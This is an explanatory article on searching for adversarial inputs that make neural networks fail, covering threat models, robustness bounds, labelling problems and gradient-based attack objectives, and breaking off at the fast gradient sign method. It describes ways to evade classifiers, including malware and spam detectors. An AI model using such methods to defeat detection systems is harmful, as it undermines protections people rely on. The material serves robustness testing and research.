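# Searching for inputs that make a neural network fail, and how this differs from training and validating it

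## Training, validation and failure search compared

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it. Its output depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Developers usually validate the trained network by scoring it on examples they held back from training. A network can score very well on these examples and still fail on inputs that look almost the same. Failure search uses optimisation to find inputs that make a trained network fail, often within seconds, without changing its parameters.

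An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that the network gets it wrong, although the right answer is still the same. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes and altered stop signs that classifiers mistook for speed limit signs. It describes machine learning systems as still vulnerable to such attacks.

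Failure search uses many of the same methods as training and, like an ordinary test, often produces an error rate. This error rate has a different meaning from a test score, and reading it as one can be falsely reassuring.

### The network, its loss and its gradient

A neural network is a function f(x; θ), where the input x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and θ stands for all the parameters. A classifier produces one score per class and assigns the input to the class with the highest score. In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) write the function as a chain of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. Each neuron in a layer multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, sums the results and adds its own constant, called the bias. It then applies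 a nonlinear activation function to the total. The most common activation function replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

Huang and colleagues give a toy network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and all biases set to zero. The weights from the input x₁ to the three neurons of the first hidden layer are 4, 0 and −1, and the weights from x₂ are 1, −2 and 1. For the input (0, 1), the three sums are 1, −2 and 1, which the activation function turns into 1, 0 and 1. The third neuron of the second hidden layer has weights −1, 4 and 9, so its sum is −1 + 0 + 9 = 8.

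Training and failure search both need a loss ℓ(f(x; θ), y), a single number that measures how wrong the output f(x; θ) is when the right answer is y. A standard choice for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right class. This loss is about 0.01 when the probability is 0.99 and rises to about 4.6 when the probability is 0.01.

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number we might change, showing how fast the loss rises or falls as that number changes slightly. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute it, first runs the network forwards and stores every intermediate value. It then works backwards from the output, multiplying the slopes of successive steps together using the chain rule.

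The procedure can be worked by hand on the toy network, with the sum of 8 as the quantity of interest. Its slopes with respect to the three first-layer outputs are the weights −1, 4 and 9. The activation function cut the middle neuron's negative sum to zero, so a slight change in that sum has no effect and the slope with respect to it is 0. One step further back, the slope with respect to x₁ is 4 × (−1) + (−1) × 9 = −13, and the slope with respect to x₂ is 1 × (−1) + 1 × 9 = 8. As a check, raising x₁ from 0 to 0.1 lowers the sum from 8 to 6.7, which matches the slope of −13.

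The same backward pass also gives slopes for the weights. For example, the weight from x₂ to the third neuron has slope 9, because that neuron passes its output on with weight 9 and x₂ equals 1. Training normally uses only the slopes for the weights, while a failure search uses the slopes for the inputs.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, a paper they first presented in 2013, wrote out the input slopes for a network with one hidden layer and an S-shaped activation function, which squeezes every sum into the range between 0 and 1. If g is the output, δₖ the value of hidden neuron k, wₖ the weight from that neuron to the output and vₖᵢ the weight from input i to that neuron, then

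∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) · Σₖ wₖ · δₖ(1 − δₖ) · vₖᵢ

Each hidden neuron provides one path from input i to the output, and the formula adds up the paths. The factors g(1 − g) are the slopes of the S-curve. They peak at 0.25 in the middle of the curve and shrink towards zero at its ends, falling to about 0.001 at g = 0.999. When a network's output is very close to 0 or 1, a search can therefore have almost no slope to follow, even if it could reach an input that produces a wrong answer.

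### Three operations on one function

Training looks for parameters that make the average loss on n training examples small:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Training adjusts the network's parameters θ in many small steps. At each step, the computer calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, usually on a small batch of examples, and changes θ slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The examples themselves don't change.

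Validation moves nothing. It takes m fresh examples, which played no part in training, and computes

(1/m) Σⱼ ℓ(f(xⱼ; θ), yⱼ)

Practitioners often keep two held-out sets, a validation set for choosing between versions of a model and a test set for the final score. The score is calculated the same way on both, and the distinction matters here only because a set used to choose the model no longer counts as unseen data.

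Failure search starts from a single example (x, y), freezes θ and looks for a changed input x′ that makes the loss large:

maximise over x′ in N(x): ℓ(f(x′; θ), y)

N(x) is the allowed set, the inputs that the search may try. In much of the literature, it contains every image within a fixed distance ε of the original photograph, where ε is the budget. When the gradient is available, a search step is like a training step, except that it changes the input x instead of the parameters θ and aims to increase the loss instead of reducing it. If a step leaves the allowed set, the search moves the input back to the nearest allowed point.

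| | Training | Validation | Failure search |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | the parameters θ | nothing | the input x |
| What stays fixed | the examples | the parameters and the examples | the parameters θ |
| Aim | lower the average loss | measure the average loss | raise the loss on one example |
| Slopes used | with respect to θ | none | with respect to x, where available |
| Product | a network | an estimate | a particular input and its loss |

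The search does not change the network's parameters, so any failure it finds is in the model that developers would deploy. Developers can later train on the inputs it finds, and adversarial training runs a new search in every round of training, but both produce a different network with its own failures.

### An estimate and a lower bound

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, set out what the different numbers measure. Write D for the distribution from which ordinary inputs come, and E for an average over it. The expected risk is the average loss on ordinary inputs:

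E[ ℓ(f(x; θ), y) ]

The worst-case risk is the largest loss on any input that D can produce at all. Nobody can compute it by brute force, since the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their dimension, and for most of those inputs nobody has written down the right answer. Uesato and colleagues therefore work with a local substitute, the adversarial risk. It takes the worst input near each ordinary one and averages over the ordinary ones:

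E[ max over x′ in N(x) of ℓ(f(x′; θ), y) ]

With a small enough budget, the right answer for x′ is still the right answer for x, which removes the need for new labels.

If the test examples come from the same distribution as the inputs in use, the test-set average is an unbiased estimate of the expected risk. It may be too high on one test set and too low on another, but it is not systematically off in either direction, and the errors shrink as the test set grows. Biggio and colleagues pointed out that the two distributions differ in spam and malware detection, because attackers rewrite their messages and files to get past the filter. Uesato and colleagues add that when a rare mistake can cause an enormous loss, the test average can vary wildly from one sample to the next.

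The result of a failure search errs in one direction only. Suppose that the largest loss anywhere in the allowed set around some photograph is 6. A weak search may stop at an input with loss 0.4 and a better one at an input with loss 5, but neither can return a loss above 6, because every input that they try belongs to the set. The same holds for every photograph, and so also for the average:

loss found by the search ≤ adversarial risk ≤ worst-case risk

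(The second inequality assumes that D can produce the changed inputs too.) The direction reverses for accuracy: a network's robust accuracy, the share of images it still classifies correctly under attack, is at most the figure that a search reports and may be far lower. A weak search therefore makes the model look safer than it is. Running the weak search on a million more photographs does not fix this, because it only gives a more precise estimate of accuracy against that search, not of robust accuracy.

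Uesato and colleagues showed how wide the gap can be. One of the systems they re-examined, which had won a 2017 competition for defences, used a second network, a denoiser, to clean each picture before an image classifier labelled it. The denoiser's designers had optimised their test images against the classifier alone and then fed them to the combined system. Uesato and colleagues repeated that test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing each pixel by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels, and the system classified 75% of the images correctly. They then treated the denoiser and the classifier as one network and followed the gradient through both, which reduced accuracy to 0% under the same limit.

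Anyone can confirm a failure without statistics by feeding the input to the network and seeing the wrong output. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because there may be no failures or the search may have been poor. One cause of a poor search is gradient masking, in which the slopes that guide the search no longer lead to failures that still exist. Putting an upper bound on the true worst case requires a different method, called verification. Huang and colleagues define it as a check that either provides a provable guarantee that a property holds or returns a counterexample. They found in 2018 that verification methods worked only on small networks or gave only approximate bounds, since even simple versions of the problem are NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently.

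### How many clean tests rule out a rare failure

Random testing has a blind spot for rare failures, and its size is easy to calculate. Let p be the unknown probability that the network fails on a randomly drawn input. If the draws are independent, the chance that N of them all pass is (1 − p)ᴺ. For a 95% upper bound, find the p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

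The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. With 95% confidence, 3,000 tests without a failure rule out failure rates above 0.0998%, or about one in a thousand, but not lower ones. A system that failed at just under that rate on a million inputs a day would still fail nearly a thousand times a day.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the exact formula for small medical trials and inverts it to calculate how many patients a trial needs. In its example, up to 31% of patients on a cancer drug suffer permanent hearing loss. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, doctors can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate under the new treatment is below 31%. Seven patients are enough because 31% is a high rate. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below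 one in a million requires about three million tests without a failure, by the same calculation.

Car safety involves rates of this kind. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a fatal accident to demonstrate, at 95% confidence, a rate of at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That distance is 3 divided by the rate.

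The bound is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, warns that regulators' use of the rule to assign frequencies can make an unobserved side effect appear more common than it is. The bound also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, so it doesn't cover inputs that somebody has optimised. A failure search can prove that a failure exists, but on its own it doesn't show how often that failure would occur in ordinary use.

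### Optimised changes against random noise

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared the two approaches directly using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. One of the networks had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and ten outputs, one per digit. It classified every training image correctly and misclassified 1.54% of the test images. This error rate is trustworthy by the ordinary standard, because with 10,000 test images its standard error is about 0.12 percentage points.

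For each image x they then looked for the smallest change r that would give the image a chosen wrong label l, while all pixels stayed in the permitted range. The exact problem is hard to solve, so they minimised a weighted sum,

c · (size of r) + ℓ(f(x + r; θ), l)

and adjusted the weight c to find a small change that still produced the label l. This version of the search lowers the loss for a wrong answer, where the formula in the comparison above raises the loss for the right one. As a measure of size they took the root-mean-square change per pixel: square the change in each pixel, average over the 784 pixels, and take the square root.

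The search succeeded on every training image, with an average change of 0.065. On the familiar brightness scale from 0 to 255 that is about 17 levels. Random noise of size 0.1, half as large again, caused no errors at all on the same images. Noise of size 0.3, more than four times the optimised change, caused 4.3%. Three of the other models gave a similar picture:

| Model | Test error, unchanged images | Average optimised change that made every training image fail | Errors after noise of 0.1 | Errors after noise of 0.3 |
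|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 200 | 1.54% | 0.065 | 0% | 4.3% |
| Two hidden layers of 100 | 1.64% | 0.058 | 0% | 5% |
| Classifier on an autoencoder | 1.9% | 0.086 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Linear classifier | 7.4% | 0.062 | 5.0% | 15.6% |

(An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input.) The linear classifier's 5.0% does not indicate that the noise did harm, since this model misclassified 6.7% of the unaltered training images.

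These are training images, on which a network might behave unusually, and the noise and the optimised changes differ in size. To address both problems, a further experiment in the same paper used test images and compared changes of equal size. Szegedy and colleagues trained three networks on halves of the training data. Optimised changes of about 0.06 to the test images raised the error rate to 100%. Noise of 0.06 raised it by at most half a percentage point, from between 2.0% and 2.1% to between 2.2% and 2.6%. With noise of size 1, the digits were hardly readable, but the networks still classified about half of them correctly.

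Szegedy and colleagues described the failures as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image is unlikely to hit. They guessed that these pockets might be extremely rare and yet lie close to practically every image, much as there are rational numbers close to every point on the number line, but they said they did not know how often the pockets occur. Their measurements show only that these networks had a low test error and a high tolerance of noise, and still had a failure close to every image tried.

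### Where the method came from

The paper by Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples famous, but the search for inputs that fool a model is older. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace it to work on spam filters in 2004. Those filters were linear, meaning they gave each word a weight and added up the results. A spammer could defeat one and keep the message readable by misspelling the words that counted most towards spam or adding words typical of legitimate mail.

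For some years many researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be more robust. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files and reported that the most aggressive evasion strategy they could conceive worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files. They suspected that the classifier's complicated nonlinear transformation was too hard to invert. Biggio and Roli reject this explanation. The strategy was in effect suited to linear classifiers, so its failure did not show how the detector would fare against a search designed to defeat it.

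Biggio and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, published such a search in the same year. The gradient gives the direction in which the classifier's output changes fastest, so the search does not need to invert the transformation. They minimised the detector's "malicious" score while keeping the modified file within a maximum distance of the original. In one demonstration, the classifier labelled an altered handwritten 3 as a 7, although it only weakly resembled one. For PDF files, they allowed the search only to add content, since removing parts can corrupt a file. Between five and ten additions were almost always enough to get past a linear detector. Neural networks at first seemed much more robust because their output was nearly flat over large regions, which made the search stall after a few steps. Adding a term that drew the search towards known harmless files allowed it to continue,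 and more of the files then evaded detection.

Szegedy and colleagues did the same kind of search for a different reason. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to learn which features of an image a deep network relies on. They expected to have to visibly alter the object or the background to change the network's answer, but the alterations they found were almost imperceptible.

### White-box, grey-box and black-box access

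To use any of the formulas above, the searcher must compute the gradient, which requires the network's parameters. Biggio and Roli sort searches by how much the searcher knows about the training data, the way the system represents its inputs, the learning algorithm, and the trained parameters.

With white-box access, the searcher has at least the network's architecture (the arrangement of layers and neurons) and parameters, which are enough to run backpropagation. Developers who test their own model have this access. Grey-box access is partial. The searcher typically knows the kind of network and the form of its inputs but has neither the parameters nor the original training data. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, also counts access to similar training data as grey-box knowledge. With black-box access, the searcher can only submit inputs and observe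 outputs.

Biggio and Roli caution against taking "black box" to mean complete ignorance. Someone who queries an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and what task it performs, and can guess fairly well what sort of pictures it was trained on. Some systems also return a confidence score with each answer, while others return only the final label. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of research on adversarial examples, found that authors used "black box" inconsistently, often for different degrees of partial access, and asked them to specify how much access they allow.

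The searcher's level of access to the network affects how strong the evidence is when a search finds no failures. A searcher with white-box access can do everything a less informed one can, and more, so Biggio and Roli treat white-box tests as the worst case and describe their results as upper bounds on the damage. The results are upper bounds only relative to less informed attackers who search equally well. A white-box search can also stop before it finds the most damaging input, as happened on the flat regions of the PDF detectors, so its result is still a lower bound on the true worst case.

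## Deciding what counts as a failure and which inputs to allow

Before starting a failure search, the tester has to write down which inputs the search may try and which outputs count as failures. Researchers call this specification a threat model, a term from computer security that they use even when nobody expects an attacker. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that a claim of robustness needs a threat model to be falsifiable. If the search could change an image without limit, it could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog and refute any such claim. Results also depend on the threat model, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against directly comparing success rates from different threat models.

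### Choosing the allowed set

When the allowed set is every image within a fixed distance of an original, testers usually measure the distance with one of two norms, which are formulas for the size of a change. If rᵢ is the change to pixel i, then

maximum norm = max |rᵢ|

Euclidean norm = √(Σ rᵢ²)

The maximum norm is the largest change to any single pixel. On an MNIST digit, a maximum-norm budget of 0.1 lets the search change each of the 784 pixels by 0.1. That change has a Euclidean norm of √(784 × 0.01) = 2.8, so it would exceed a Euclidean budget of 2. But the Euclidean budget would let the search turn four pixels from black (0) to white (1), since √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2.

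Both norms are exact and easy to enforce during a search, but neither matches human vision well. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, note that people hardly notice when a photograph shifts by one pixel, although for most images the shift is a large change in either norm. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple. This change had a Euclidean norm of 19, the same as imperceptible random noise added to the photograph.

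A patch is a small region of an image where the search may change the pixels by any amount, leaving the rest of the image unchanged. It can represent a sticker on a road sign or dirt on a lens. Patches suit systems that use cameras, because a camera does not reproduce tiny changes faithfully. In slides for a talk, Mathis Hammel noted that small pixel changes to a traffic sign are very sensitive to camera noise, angle and lighting, and that larger stickers are less affected.

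For rotations, shifts, fog or rain, the search adjusts a few settings instead of hundreds of pixels. These changes happen even without an attacker. Sometimes every combination can be tried. For example, whole-degree rotations of up to 10 degrees either way, combined with whole-pixel shifts of up to 2 pixels in each direction, give only 21 × 5 × 5 = 525 versions of an image. Weather is harder to test because the result depends on how realistic the simulated fog or rain is.

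A tester can also allow any natural input, without requiring it to be close to an original. Gilmer and colleagues describe how users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that recognises hot dogs, fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. Such inputs are closest to those a deployed system receives, but somebody has to label each one.

Where there is an attacker, Gilmer and colleagues sort the allowed inputs by what the attacker needs to preserve:

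| Requirement on the input | Example |
|---|---|
| People cannot tell it from a given original | No convincing real case found |
| It keeps the content of a given original | A pirated boxing match, which viewers will still watch if the picture is cropped |
| It looks like a genuine input | A disguise that also gets past a security guard |
| It carries a certain kind of content | An advertisement in a spam email |
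| None | Any object that unlocks a stolen phone through its face recognition |

### Knowing the right answer

A search produces inputs that nobody has labelled. If the search makes only small changes to a labelled input, the tester can assume that the original label still applies. This makes checking automatic but limits the search to inputs close to known examples.

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, avoided labels by comparing several networks that do the same job. Their search starts from an input x that all the networks place in the same class c. It picks one network, j, and changes x to increase

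Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ · Fⱼ(x)[c]

where Fₖ(x)[c] is the confidence of network k in class c and λ sets the balance between the two parts. The search therefore keeps the other networks confident in the old answer while pushing network j away from it. A further term rewards inputs that activate neurons no earlier test had activated, so that the search does not keep finding the same fault. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left on a road image but steered right, into the guardrail, when the image was slightly darker. Across 15 networks and five datasets, the program needed about a second on a laptop to find each such input.

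*On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) explains that software testers call this kind of comparison a pseudo-oracle because it stands in for a source of right answers. If two classifiers disagree and only one answer can be right, at least one of them is wrong, but the comparison alone does not show which. It also misses any mistake that all the networks share, which is a risk in the driving test because Pei and colleagues trained all three networks on the same images.

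Another option is to count it as a failure when the network breaks a rule that must hold even if nobody knows the exact answer. A car should steer the same way if the picture becomes a little darker, and in a simulator the rule can be that the car does not collide with anything. For malware, Carlini and colleagues note that the change need not be small as long as the program keeps its malicious behaviour. Pei and colleagues applied this idea to Android apps. They allowed the search only to add entries to the manifest, a file that lists details such as the permissions an app requests, so that the app kept working. The tester has to check how far a rule extends, because nobody could tell which way the road turns in a sufficiently dark picture.

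Finally, the tester can ask people to label the inputs. Tramèr and colleagues showed 40 people 100 digits each, half of them altered, and counted a label as changed if at least 70% agreed on a different digit. This is reliable for clear images (everyone agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits) but too slow to use at every step of a search. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends it when the true label has become ambiguous and no algorithm can infer it.

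### When the budget changes the right answer

Tramèr and colleagues used this survey to check whether changes within common budgets for MNIST leave an image's correct label unchanged. For each of 100 digits, a program searched for a similar image of a different digit and used it to alter the original within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

| Maximum-norm budget | People saw a different digit, automatic changes | People saw a different digit, changes by hand |
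|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

With a budget of 0.4, the search can raise a black pixel to 0.4 and lower a white one to 0.6. A network that treats every pixel below 0.5 as black would still recover the original digit, while a person may see a different digit drawn in grey. With a budget of 0.5, the search could turn every digit into the same uniform grey image, and a network can give only one answer for that image.

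Allowing changes that are too large can make a network look better than it is. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network that was mathematically proven to keep at least 87% accuracy on the test set under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people on only 63%. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with them on 12%. The proof was correct, but it assumed that the original labels were still correct after the changes.

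The opposite error, counting a reasonable answer as a failure, occurs even at a standard budget. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with the usual maximum-norm budget of 8 out of 255 brightness levels. Their best network, a record at the time, classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly under attack. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 images it had misclassified. For 727 of them, at most one of the four gave the original label, and no person gave it with high confidence. For 39% of these 727, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Leaving out all 727 raises the network's score to 79.49%. The exact share is uncertain because there were only three human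 judges, all from the research team, but 100% on the original test is clearly the wrong target.

No single distance measure solves this problem for every image. A perfect measure would always place inputs with the same right answer closer together than inputs with different right answers. Tramèr and colleagues proved that building such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because one could then label any input by copying the label of its nearest labelled example. Testers can avoid setting a limit on the size of changes in advance by searching for the smallest change to each image that causes a failure, then reporting the average or median size over many images. They still have to check that changes of that size don't alter the right answer.

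### Which error, with what knowledge and how many tries

A search can look for any error or for one chosen error. In the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), C(x′) is the class that the classifier assigns to the changed input, y is the right class and y* is a wrong class that the searcher has picked:

any error: C(x′) ≠ y

one chosen error: C(x′) = y*

What counts as a failure depends on which mistakes do harm. A malware detector's developers may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. Under the same conditions, a search for any error should succeed at least as often as a search for one kind of error, because finding that kind counts as a success in both. If it succeeds less often, Gilmer and colleagues treat this as a sign that the search for any error was incomplete.

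The threat model also specifies what the searcher knows, which can range from every detail of the network to only its outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that an attacker knows how a defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, but only if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system.

The number of tries an attacker gets can matter as much as the attacker's knowledge. Gilmer and colleagues note that a social network might ban a user at the first prohibited upload, which would make an attack that needs thousands of queries unrealistic. They also consider whether the attacker or the developers move first. If developers can respond to an attack, they can collect the attacker's inputs and use them to retrain the model. Most research assumes the harder case, in which the developers commit to a model before the attacker searches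 for its weaknesses.

### A specification for a digit reader

Suppose that a post office wants to know whether scanner faults and crooked envelopes could make its digit reader misread a postcode. There is no attacker, but the office wants to find the worst case. A complete specification could look like this:

| Item | Choice |
|---|---|
| Model | The final network with fixed parameters; inputs of 28 × 28 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1 |
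| Starting images | 10,000 labelled digits that played no part in training |
| Allowed set for scanner faults | Every pixel within 0.1 of its original value and between 0 and 1 |
| Allowed set for crooked envelopes | The 525 combinations of rotations up to 10 degrees and shifts up to 2 pixels |
| Failure | The network gives its highest score to a digit other than the right one |
| Right answer | The original label, unless at least three of five people read the altered image as another digit |
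| Goal | Any error, since every wrong digit can misdirect a letter |
| Knowledge | Full access to the parameters |
| Tries per image | 20 random starting points with 100 gradient steps each for scanner faults; all 525 versions for crooked envelopes |
| Result | Robust accuracy for each allowed set, and the share of images that survive both |

Limits on how much the search can change an input keep the original label correct. With a budget of 0.1, a black pixel cannot become brighter than 0.1, so the search can add only faint strokes. A rotation limit of 180 degrees would allow the search to turn a 6 into a 9.

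Suppose the network misreads 100 unaltered digits and the search for scanner faults finds failures on another 600. If people read 40 of those 600 altered images as a different digit, the office can leave them out, as Bartoldson and colleagues did. The network then has no known failure on 9,300 of the remaining 9,960 images, or 93.4%, which is an upper limit on its true robust accuracy on them.

### Do small changes matter in practice?

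Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences used much the same rules, in which the attacker is given a random input and may change it only slightly, as measured by some norm. Many of these papers cited security as their motive, but their examples rarely fitted the rules. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. An attacker can also submit unaltered images until the network misclassifies one, and many defences made this easier by raising the error rate on normal images.

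Gilmer and colleagues also tested the strongest MNIST defence of the time, which had withstood many attempts to break it within its maximum-norm budget of 0.3. When they left each digit intact and let the search change the background freely, accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing random lines across the images also caused misclassifications, typically after six tries. The defence's resistance to small changes did not extend to other changes that leave the digit readable.

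Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of what attackers do. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. A security company gave them about 9,000 phishing samples from July 2022 that its detector had been uncertain about. Most looked unlike anything in the training data, and the few they examined more closely used tricks known for decades. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the teams that came first and third relied only on their knowledge of phishing and needed 320 and 608 queries.

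This evidence is incomplete because a page that fooled the company's detector completely would not be among the uncertain cases, and victims may not know that an attacker used optimisation. Apruzzese and colleagues answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Recent work has extended the argument without settling it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to systems that detect network intrusions, where outsiders have no access to the gradient and attackers cannot vary the measured features independently. It concludes that the benefits of most defences against gradient-based attacks do not justify their drawbacks in this setting. However, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that an attacker could run a similar search by trying random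 changes and keeping the best. Although this is an assumption about what attackers could do, it shows why a tester might use gradients even if no attacker does. Gradients can quickly expose weaknesses that others could find by trial and error.

Carlini and colleagues accept that small-norm changes do not match real threats well, but they defend the test by arguing that a model that fails it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote both this paper and the one by Gilmer and colleagues, had helped introduce the small-norm test as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. In a dissenting passage of the 2018 paper, he argued that errors can matter for security even if they make up a negligible share of inputs, because an attacker can easily find and repeat them.

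Whether a failure found in testing is realistic depends on how the changes allowed in the test relate to those an attacker can make. If an attacker can upload an image file directly, they can make small pixel changes, so a failure caused by such changes is realistic. If the image has to pass through a camera, the attacker may be unable to produce the exact pixels, and only a test with the camera can show whether the weakness remains. Good results are harder to generalize from one kind of change to another. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) tested leading CIFAR-10 networks under several norms and found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between their average and worst-case robustness. A developer who reports a high score under one norm still has to test the other changes that the system will encounter.

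## Searching with the gradient, step by step

Once the specification is written, a tester with access to the parameters must still choose a number for the search to push up or down and a rule for moving through the allowed set. A poor choice of either can make the search miss failures that a better search finds in a few steps.

### Cross-entropy or margin

A classifier's scores, one per class, also go by the name of logits. The softmax function turns the scores z₁, …, z_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

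pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The usual training loss, −log p_y for the right class y, is the cross-entropy, and many searches simply try to raise it. The main alternative is to lower the margin, the gap between the right class and its nearest rival:

m = z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ

The network is wrong exactly when m is negative. Cross-entropy has no such threshold when there are more than two classes. For example, if the correct class has probability 0.4, the cross-entropy is 0.92 whether the network is right or wrong. The network is right if nine other classes share the remaining 0.6 equally, but wrong if one of them has probability 0.5.

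The two objectives also have different slopes. Writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to the input,

∇(cross-entropy) = −(1 − p_y) · ∇z_y + Σᵢ≠y pᵢ · ∇zᵢ

With two classes, this equals −(1 − p_y) · ∇m, so both objectives move the search in the same direction, but the cross-entropy slope shrinks as p_y approaches 1. At a margin of 20, 1 − p_y is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so it rounds p_y to 1 and the first term becomes zero. At much larger margins, the other terms can round to zero too.

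*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) demonstrates the effect on a CIFAR-10 network. A 100-step search on cross-entropy made almost no progress because nearly every slope was zero. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which changes none of the network's decisions, made the same search a much more accurate test of robustness. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares objectives across many networks. In the most extreme case, a network appeared to keep 79.12% accuracy under a cross-entropy search but only 40.07% under a margin search with the same number of steps.

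An earlier comparison shows that the margin has to be computed from the scores, not the probabilities. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) tried seven objectives on MNIST digits, looking for the smallest change that would produce a randomly chosen wrong label. The search succeeded in 44% of cases with the margin between probabilities and in 100% with the margin between scores. It also always succeeded with cross-entropy, but the changes were on average a quarter larger than with the score margin (4.35 against 3.47 in Euclidean norm).

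They explained the difference by following the straight line from an image to its adversarial example. The score of the wrong class rises almost linearly, so its probability traces an S-curve, flat at first and then steep. Their search minimises the size of the change plus c times the objective. A value of c large enough to get the search moving on the flat part is far too large on the steep part, where the search no longer keeps the change small. They measured an average slope of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example.

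The margin does not always find more failures than cross-entropy. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, it found more on 12 of 15 CIFAR-10 networks with a maximum-norm budget, but fewer on the other three and on all five MNIST networks. One possible reason is that the margin ignores every rival class except the nearest. A failure counts whichever objective led to it, so it is sensible to run both searches and count an image as broken if either succeeds.

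A later objective, from Croce and Hein, removes the effect of scale by dividing the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 10, 6 and 2, the ratio is 4/8 = 0.5, and it stays 0.5 if all three scores are multiplied by 100. Across 43 networks, the plain margin did up to 21% worse than this ratio and never more than 5% better.

Yu and colleagues kept cross-entropy but rescale the scores before every step:

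ℓ( t · z / (highest score − second-highest score), y )

Choosing t to make the factor in front of the margin's slope as large as possible minimizes the harm from rounding. With two classes, the best t is about 1.28, which keeps the rescaled probability of the right class at 78% however confident the network is. On one CIFAR-10 network, 100 steps with this objective reduced accuracy to 65.95%, compared with 65.87% for an ensemble of attacks with at least 4,900 steps. On another, the figures were 47.05% and 39.76%, so a good objective does not always replace a longer and more varied search. Fixing t at 1 gave nearly the same results on most networks, which suggests that the rescaling matters much more than the exact value of t.

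### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a search that computes the gradient once and takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x; θ), y))

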